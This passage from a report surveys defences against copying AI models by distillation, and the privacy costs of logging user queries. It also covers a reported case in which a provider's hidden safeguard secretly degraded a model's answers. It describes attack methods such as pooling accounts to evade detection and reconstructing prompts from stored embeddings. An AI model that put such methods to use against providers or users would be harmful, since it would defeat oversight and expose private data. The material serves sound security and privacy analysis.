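| Copier who altered a few real digits | 10,000 | 74 seconds | 91 seconds | 81.4% |
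| Copier with unrelated photographs | 10,000 | 74 seconds | 5.9 hours | 98.7% |
| Copier with invented inputs | 2,000,000 | 4 hours | 3.2 days | 95.2% |

The copier that used real digits made the best copy with almost no extra wait. The same happened on CIFAR-10, where the honest customer waited 23% longer and the best copier waited 24% longer. Even the six-hour delay may not deter a company, since it can leave a computer running overnight.

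The honest customers in this test sent random samples of the same kind of picture that the model was trained on. A customer with unusual handwriting or poor photographs might make the voters disagree more often and get harder puzzles, which would take longest on slow computers. A customer with unusually easy pictures might also get harder puzzles, because the server uses the size of the difference from normal and ignores its direction.

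A copier can also spread queries over many accounts to keep each account's total low. Dziedzic and colleagues suggest pricing each query separately to prevent this, but leave this for future work. The voting system would be hard to adapt to a large language model, because the provider would have to train many more models.

### Returning altered probabilities

*ModelGuard* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) changes the probabilities returned by an image classifier to mislead anyone trying to copy the model as much as possible without making the answers useless to customers.

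Let *y* be the classifier's true list of probabilities and *ŷ* the list it returns. A copier who knows about the defence will try to undo the changes, so let *ỹ* be the copier's best reconstruction of *y*. The provider then chooses *ŷ* to:

maximise *L*(*ỹ*, *y*)

subject to Σ |*ŷ*ₖ − *y*ₖ| ≤ ε

*L* measures the error in the copier's reconstruction, and ε limits the total change across all the classes. The most likely class must also stay the same, and the returned numbers must still be valid probabilities.

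The provider doesn't know how the copier will reconstruct *y*, so it can't solve this directly. One version of ModelGuard assumes the copier won't try to reconstruct *y*. It moves probability towards the classes the model considers least likely. For example, with ε = 0.4, it would change (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) to (0.50, 0.25, 0.25). When a naive copier targeted a model that recognises 256 kinds of object, this reduced the copy's accuracy from 83.0% to 56.0%. But a copier who knew the method could make a table of original and altered lists, look up each answer in it, and bring the copy's accuracy back up to 80.8%.

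The other version replaces many different lists with the same one, so the copier can't undo the change exactly. For each class, the provider keeps a record of lists it has returned. If a new list is within ε of one in the record, the customer gets the recorded list. Otherwise the customer gets the new list unaltered, and the provider adds it to the record. Suppose the record contains (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) and the model now produces (0.60, 0.30, 0.10). The total difference is 0.20, so with ε = 0.4 the customer gets the recorded list.

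If several recorded lists are close enough, the provider always uses the oldest. If it used the nearest instead, the answer to a repeated query might change as the record grew, and a copier could learn something from the change.

Tang and colleagues tried several ways of copying four models, using 50,000 photographs for the strongest attacks. The table gives the accuracy of the best copy, with ε = 1.0:

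| Original model | Original's accuracy | No defence | Second version of ModelGuard | Label only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 kinds of object | 85.7% | 83.0% | 75.2% | 75.8% |
| 200 kinds of bird | 82.2% | 71.3% | 55.6% | 53.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.1% | 66.0% | 59.7% | 61.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.7% | 87.9% | 85.4% | 86.2% |

ModelGuard protected the models about as well as returning only the label, while still giving customers some of the information in the probabilities. Neither defence helped much on CIFAR-10, because with only ten classes an attacker can make a good copy from the labels alone.

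Customers' labels stay correct, but a limit (ε) of 1.0 allows large changes in confidence. The system could report a confidence of 95% as 46%, which would matter to a clinic that sends uncertain scans to a doctor. Tang and colleagues measured how well a customer could use the altered confidence values to recognise pictures of a kind the model was never meant to handle, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect recognition scores 1. The score was at least 0.8 for ε up to 0.75, and in most cases stayed above 0.7 until ε reached 1.5. When customers received only labels, the score was 0.5.

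### Making a language model's text less useful to copiers

A language model's customers receive text, so a provider has to change the words themselves. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) proposes doing this as the model writes. The provider uses a small "proxy" student model to estimate how much each possible next token would harm a copier's student if it trained on that token. It then adjusts the scores:

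new score = original score + λ × estimated harm

A larger λ misleads the copier more but makes the text worse. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and estimated harms of 0, 1 and 3. With λ = 0.5, their probabilities become 39%, 32% and 29%, so the model picks the last token, a poor choice, almost three times as often as before.

According to *Antidistillation Sampling*, students learn much less from this text than from ordinary random text of the same quality. But *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) reports that the method often produces ungrammatical reasoning, nonsense words and loops of repeated tokens. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) suggests rewriting the reasoning afterwards so that people can still follow it. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that such defences fail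 once the copier trains the student further by reinforcement learning.

### The "lossless" method

Diao and colleagues designed a method that leaves the model's scores alone and changes only the random numbers used to choose tokens. It has three steps:

1. Put each query in a group with others of similar meaning.
2. Count how many queries this account has already sent in that group.
3. Use a secret function of the group and the count to produce the seed for the random numbers.

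Two accounts that each ask their first question about fractions get the same seed, so if the questions are identical, they get the same answer. A single account never gets the same seed twice.

For someone with one account, every possible answer is therefore exactly as likely as before, and the answers to successive queries are still independent of one another. Only the relationship between different accounts' answers changes. Someone who pools 50 accounts and sends 20 queries from each would normally get 1,000 independent answers. In the simplest version of the method, they would get 20 answers, each repeated 50 times.

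The claim about single users follows from the design, as long as outsiders can't distinguish the seeded numbers from random ones. The experiments add little evidence for it. Diao and colleagues found that the quality of one user's images stayed close to the model's usual level, but they didn't measure what a single user of the language model would receive.

They did measure how much the method hurt copiers. The language-model students answered school mathematics questions (GSM8K), harder mathematics questions (MATH) and programming problems (HumanEval):

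| Test | Student | Before distillation | After ordinary distillation | With the lossless method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% |
| GSM8K | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% |
| MATH | Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% |
| MATH | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% |
| HumanEval | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% |

The students kept 56% to 81% of the improvement they would otherwise have made. (The paper's text gives larger losses on GSM8K, but they don't match the accuracies in its results.) In the image test, the damage depended heavily on how thoroughly the provider shared the random numbers and how accurately it grouped the queries. The error score of the student's images rose from 8.5 to 29.8 when both were at 100%, but only to 9.2 when both were at 70%.

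The copier in the language tests was also rather wasteful, because it collected answers to ten wordings of every question. A copier that asked ten different questions instead would probably lose less. A copier could also send all the questions on one topic through the same account, where the answers stay independent. Diao and colleagues acknowledge this but think the provider's groups would be very hard to work out, though a rough sort by topic might be enough.

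Honest users with many accounts would notice the change too. Diao and colleagues give the example of large academic evaluations, which would get less varied answers, and suggest offering them separate access.

### Evidence that a model learned from another

A provider that can't prevent copying may still be able to prove it later by watermarking its model's text. One common kind of watermark uses a secret key and the preceding words to split the vocabulary in half at each token, then slightly raises the probability of the tokens in one half, called "green" tokens. Readers are unlikely to notice, but a model trained on enough of this text may learn the same bias.

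To test a suspect model, the provider has it write *n* tokens and counts the green ones, *g*. A model that never learned from the watermarked text should choose green tokens about half the time, so the provider calculates:

*z* = (*g* − *n*/2) / √(*n*/4)

If 5,200 of 10,000 tokens are green, *z* is 4. An innocent model would score at least that high about once in 32,000 tests, which is the false positive rate for a threshold of 4. The calculation assumes that each token is independent evidence, so the provider has to leave out repeated phrases.

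A 2024 study by Sander and colleagues, cited by Diao and colleagues, found that such traces persist in a student even if watermarked text made up only a small part of its training data. Further training on other text would probably weaken the traces, so the provider would need a longer sample. If the share of green tokens fell from 52% to 51%, reaching the same *z* would take 40,000 tokens. At 50.1%, it would take four million. A copier could also remove much of the pattern by having another model paraphrase the answers before training on them.

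An owner can also put a watermark into the model itself, by training a classifier to give odd labels to a few secret pictures. The owner checks whether a suspected copy gives the same labels. If an unrelated model would give each planted label 1% of the time, the chance that it would match at least five out of 20 is about one in 730,000. Unlike a watermark added while the model writes, this method requires changing the original model. A fingerprint test usually requires no such change. The owner finds inputs on which the original already gives distinctive answers, and checks whether the suspected copy gives the same ones.

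A positive watermark test shows that a model learned from marked text, but not who collected that text, since the developer might have found it on public web pages. The provider also has to be able to query the suspect model, so none of these methods helps against someone who keeps the copy private. Tang and colleagues point out this weakness in watermarks.

### Should a provider secretly give worse answers?

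The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillation attempts. According to Help Net Security, the detailed advice depends on how certain the provider is. If it suspects copying, it can shorten the reasoning, vary the style, or reach the correct answer by different routes. It can also move the suspected copiers to a weaker model without telling them. If it has confirmed the copying, it can secretly alter the answers. Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*, also describes secret alterations as a measure for requests that the provider is highly confident are malicious.

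The argument for secrecy is that copiers who are refused or banned realise the provider has found them and switch to another account, whereas copiers who don't know will keep paying for data that makes their model worse. However, the agencies also say that these companies test the quality of the answers to detect countermeasures. An organised copier can send the same prompt through several accounts and compare the results. An honest customer with one account can't make that comparison, and so may be the last to find out.

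When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a hidden safeguard gave worse answers to some requests. Punto Informatico's *Fable 5 peggiorava le risposte senza avvisare, Anthropic si scusa* says it targeted suspected distillation, while Anthropic's announcement refers more broadly to "frontier LLM development". The safeguard also affected researchers evaluating the model, who couldn't know whether they were testing the real Fable 5. Clubic's *Anthropic s'excuse* reports that the measure was described in the model's system card, a long technical document published with it, but that hardly anyone reads such documents. One user objected that Anthropic was taking people's money and poisoning their code, and said that an open refusal would have been acceptable.

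Anthropic apologised within days, and Dent (2026) covered the reversal in *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*. Flagged requests now go to an older model, Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice each time. According to Punto Informatico, Anthropic said it had originally hidden the safeguard because this made it quicker to introduce and caused fewer false positives. But customers can't report false positives they don't know about, so hiding the safeguard also makes them harder to count.

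Limiting secret changes to customers whom a second check confirms as copiers would reduce the harm. In the earlier example, about ten honest customers would get worse answers instead of about 1,000. Those ten could still end up with faulty code or a wrong medical summary, and they wouldn't know to appeal.

Evidence strong enough to justify secretly giving someone bad answers is usually strong enough to justify a ban. The only extra benefit of bad answers is the time and money the copier wastes before noticing, which may not be much if the copier checks for them. When the evidence is weaker, openly switching the user to another model is easier to defend. This warns a copier, but it also lets an honest customer complain, rephrase the request or go elsewhere.

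## What does recording every query cost users?

The main harm to users is that their private text stays on someone else's computers, where a reviewer, a thief or a court may later obtain it. Anthropic and OpenAI generally keep API customers' prompts for up to 30 days, and Anthropic may keep flagged ones for two years. Storing embeddings instead of text protects users only partly. In 2026, researchers exactly reconstructed 47% of short health-related prompts from one commercial model's embeddings. Hashes and summary counts reveal less, but they also let a monitor detect less.

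### What a monitor has to keep

A filter that checks each prompt on its own doesn't need to store anything, but stateful detectors and window tests need a record of earlier queries. Linking accounts also requires payment details, IP addresses and request times, which can identify a person even when the prompts don't.

How long a provider stores queries limits which attacks it can notice. If the provider deletes its logs after 30 days, an attacker who sends ten variations of a prompt each month will never have more than about ten in the log. But at that rate, sending 300 variations would take two and a half years, so a short storage period is still useful against attackers who need to work faster.

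### How long Anthropic and OpenAI keep prompts

Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* and OpenAI's guide to data controls give the following rules for API customers:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts and answers | Deletes them within 30 days | Keeps them in abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days |
| Exceptions | Keeps flagged text for up to 2 years and classifier scores for up to 7 | Keeps logs longer if the law requires it, or to protect its services or other people from harm |
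| Customers with "zero data retention" | Doesn't store text after answering, unless the law requires it or a safety system flags it | Leaves text out of the logs, but keeps images that may show child sexual abuse |

Anthropic's *API and data retention* states the first rule differently, saying that the company doesn't retain prompts and answers by default, except with its most capable models. Both pages could be right if "within 30 days" often means immediately, but a customer can't tell from them how long Anthropic keeps a particular prompt.

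Customers need approval for zero data retention, and even then Anthropic keeps its safety classifiers' results and may keep a flagged conversation for up to two years. A false alarm can therefore reduce a customer's privacy even if it doesn't block a query.

Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required that conversations with its most capable models be stored for 30 days, even for businesses that previously had zero retention, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. This lets the company look for misuse that shows only across many requests. *Covered Models* lists versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as after an automated flag, and each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers can't alter.

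When a user deletes a chat on Anthropic's consumer products, the company removes it from storage within 30 days. If a user allows training on their chats, Anthropic may keep those chats, without identifying details, for up to five years.

### Leaving the logs with the customer

Many businesses, especially in regulated industries, found the 30-day rule difficult to accept. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes an alternative that the company planned to introduce in stages from autumn 2026. The customer stores the logs in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse recent traffic there and send any alerts to the customer, whose staff investigate. In the meantime, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention.

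OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar system called Private Safety Processing. The customer either stores the content itself or holds the keys to encrypted content on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI learns only the category and severity of an alert, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. However, OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw a customer's zero retention on particular models if it needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk. Its staff may then read content that its classifiers flag.

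Both designs keep readable logs away from the provider's employees and anyone who breaks into the provider's storage. The automated system still has to process the prompts, so the customer has to trust it to send out only the alert. Sending alerts to the customer also works better against someone who has stolen a bank employee's login than against a customer that is copying the model, because that customer would be investigating itself.

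### Recovering text from embeddings

A monitor could store embeddings instead of text, and some sellers present this as a privacy protection. HiddenLayer says in its data sheet that its product preserves privacy by observing only "vectorized inputs". The 2022 launch text in DEVOPSdigest calls the vectors "contextless".

Whether a vector hides anything depends on how the customer's software makes it. A bank might turn a $250 payment at 2 p.m. by a 52-year-old into the vector (250, 14, 52), which anyone who learns the order of the columns can read. An image classifier's vector may be the picture itself, stored as pixel values. Text embeddings hide more, because no single number stands for a word. But an attacker can often use a second model to reconstruct the text from its embedding, a technique called embedding inversion.

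Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, use a method that Morris and colleagues published in 2023:

1. Collect many public texts and get their embeddings from the same embedding model that the victim uses.
2. Train a model to guess a text from its embedding.
3. Give it the stolen embedding, then calculate the embedding of its guess.
4. Have another model improve the guess, based on how the two embeddings differ.
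5. Repeat the last two steps until the guess stops getting closer.

The attack measures closeness by cosine similarity. For embeddings scaled to length 1, this means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. Suppose the stolen embedding is (0.60, 0.80):

| Guess | Its embedding | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| "Where is the clinic?" | (1.00, 0.00) | 0.60 |
| "What helps a sore knee?" | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.96 |
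| "What helps a sore hip?" | (0.60, 0.80) | 1.00 |

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, which makes it much less likely that two different texts will match this well.

In their best setting, Morris and colleagues recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly. Elaasar and Lopes tried newer embedding models on texts of 60 to 80 characters, with 800 texts of each kind. They counted a reconstruction as exact if it differed only in capitals or spacing:

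| Embedding model | Health-related prompts recovered | General prompts recovered |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | 47.4% | 24.5% |
| Mistral's mistral-embed | 31.6% | 18.5% |
| GTR-base, an open model | 14.8% | 11.1% |

The texts and settings were different, so the lower percentages don't show that embeddings have become safer since 2023. The health prompts were questions rather than medical records, and they may have been easier to reconstruct because many follow the same pattern, such as "What are the symptoms of...". Many inexact reconstructions were still close to the original, but the researchers didn't measure how often these got a name or a number right.

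Training the attack on OpenAI's model took about 61 hours on five GPUs, which a serious attacker could afford. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) notes that every known reconstruction attack needs either access to the embedding model or a set of leaked texts with their embeddings. One recent attack, Zero2Text, needs only the ability to query the embedding model, with no leaked texts or advance training. Keeping the embedding model private should therefore help, but not against an insider or a thief who can use it.

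Another defence is to add random noise to each embedding before storing it. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) describes an attack that trains a network to remove the noise, then reconstructs the text from the cleaned embedding. More noise might stop the attack, but it would also make it harder for the monitor to match similar queries. Elaasar and Lopes recommend controlling who can access stored embeddings. They also warn that a company that keeps only embeddings to reduce the personal data it holds may still be keeping recoverable text.

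Turning an input into a vector is not enough to make it private, although the evidence here doesn't show that anyone has reconstructed data from HiddenLayer's vectors.

### Hashes and counts

Hashes are harder to reverse because similar texts have unrelated hashes, so an attacker can't get closer to the answer step by step. But an attacker can hash every likely input and look for a match. There are only 10 billion possible ten-digit phone numbers, so a computer that hashed a billion a second could try them all in ten seconds. Mixing in a secret value, as Blacklight does, prevents this as long as the value stays secret.

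An Anthropic API feature compares one request with the next. Anthropic says that to do this, it briefly keeps hashes and estimated token counts, but not the prompts.

A count such as "4,000 queries on Tuesday, of which 12 raised alarms" reveals nothing about what anyone wrote, but counts for small groups can reveal more. If a company reports that 14 of its 50 employees have asked a chatbot about depression, and then reports 13 of 49 after one person leaves, readers can work out that the person who left was one of the 14.

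| What the provider stores | What a thief could learn | What a monitor could detect |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | Everything the user typed | Any pattern in the text |
| Embeddings | Often the wording or the general meaning | Similar queries and unusual mixes of topics |
| Hashes with a secret value | Which queries share material | Exact copies and matching segments |
| Counts | How much each account was used, and when | Sudden or unusually heavy use |

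### Studying conversations in aggregate

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built to learn how people use Claude without having staff read their conversations. It works in five steps:

1. A language model extracts features of each conversation, such as its topic, and leaves out private details.
2. The system turns these descriptions into embeddings and groups similar ones.
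3. It drops groups that contain too few conversations or accounts.
4. A model writes a title and short summary for each remaining group.
5. A model checks the summaries and removes any that still contain private information.

To measure accuracy, the researchers generated 19,476 conversations whose topics they knew. Clio put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. In a privacy test on 5,000 real conversations, they found no private information in the final summaries. This is weak evidence about rare leaks, because each summary covers many conversations, so the test produced far fewer than 5,000 summaries. Tamkin and colleagues also say it is difficult to give a formal guarantee such as differential privacy for summaries written in ordinary language.

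Clio has helped Anthropic catch misuse, such as many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic, although no single conversation broke the rules. But in these safety investigations, Anthropic doesn't drop small groups or run the final privacy check, and a few authorised employees can trace the results to individual accounts. The privacy test therefore doesn't apply to the version of Clio that catches attackers.

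*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested whether an outsider could extract private information from the ordinary version of Clio by planting conversations in its data. The researchers ran a copy of Clio on their own computers, with 1,000 real chats and 100 invented patients. The attacker knew each patient's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to learn their illness from the published summaries. With Claude models running the system, the attacker succeeded for 39% of patients, compared with 22% by guessing from the known facts alone.

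In another test, the attacker knew five symptoms and answered only when a summary named an illness. These answers were always right and covered 26% of patients. With 100,000 chats in the data, they covered 2% (two of 100 patients). These tests left out Clio's final privacy check, but the researchers examined it separately and found that it missed major leaks.

Anthropic acknowledged the general risk but questioned how practical the attack would be. In 2026, Anthropic let three outside research groups run studies with the system, now called Anthropic Insights. Each study used about 250,000 conversations, and Anthropic checked every group's summary by hand before sharing it. Auditors couldn't identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit didn't consider outsiders who plant conversations.

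### Laws that require logs and laws that limit them

The European Union's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to record events automatically. Providers generally have to keep these logs for at least six months, unless other laws, particularly data protection laws, provide otherwise. The systems must also be resilient to data poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality, and the protections may include ways to detect such attacks.

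These duties don't apply yet. A law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as toys.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets a company process only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and keep it in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires. Security can be a legitimate purpose, so the regulation doesn't forbid monitoring. But a provider would find it easier to justify keeping hashes of prompts for 30 days than keeping everyone's full prompts for two years.

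A company can often satisfy both laws, because the AI Act doesn't generally require it to log every input in full. A hiring system's log might contain the time, the model version, the decision and a reference number, while the applicant's CV stays in a separate file with its own deletion date.

### The 2025 order to keep ChatGPT logs

Once a provider has stored queries, other people may find uses for them. The New York Times and other publishers sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted evidence of how ChatGPT used their articles. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT's output logs, including conversations that users had deleted, which OpenAI normally erased within 30 days.

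OpenAI's duty to preserve new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, but it still had to keep those it had already saved under the order. In November, the judge ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. Most of the people who wrote them had nothing to do with the lawsuit, and removing names doesn't always hide the identity of someone who has described their job, town and illness in the same chat.

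The preservation order didn't affect API customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had no stored prompts of theirs to preserve.
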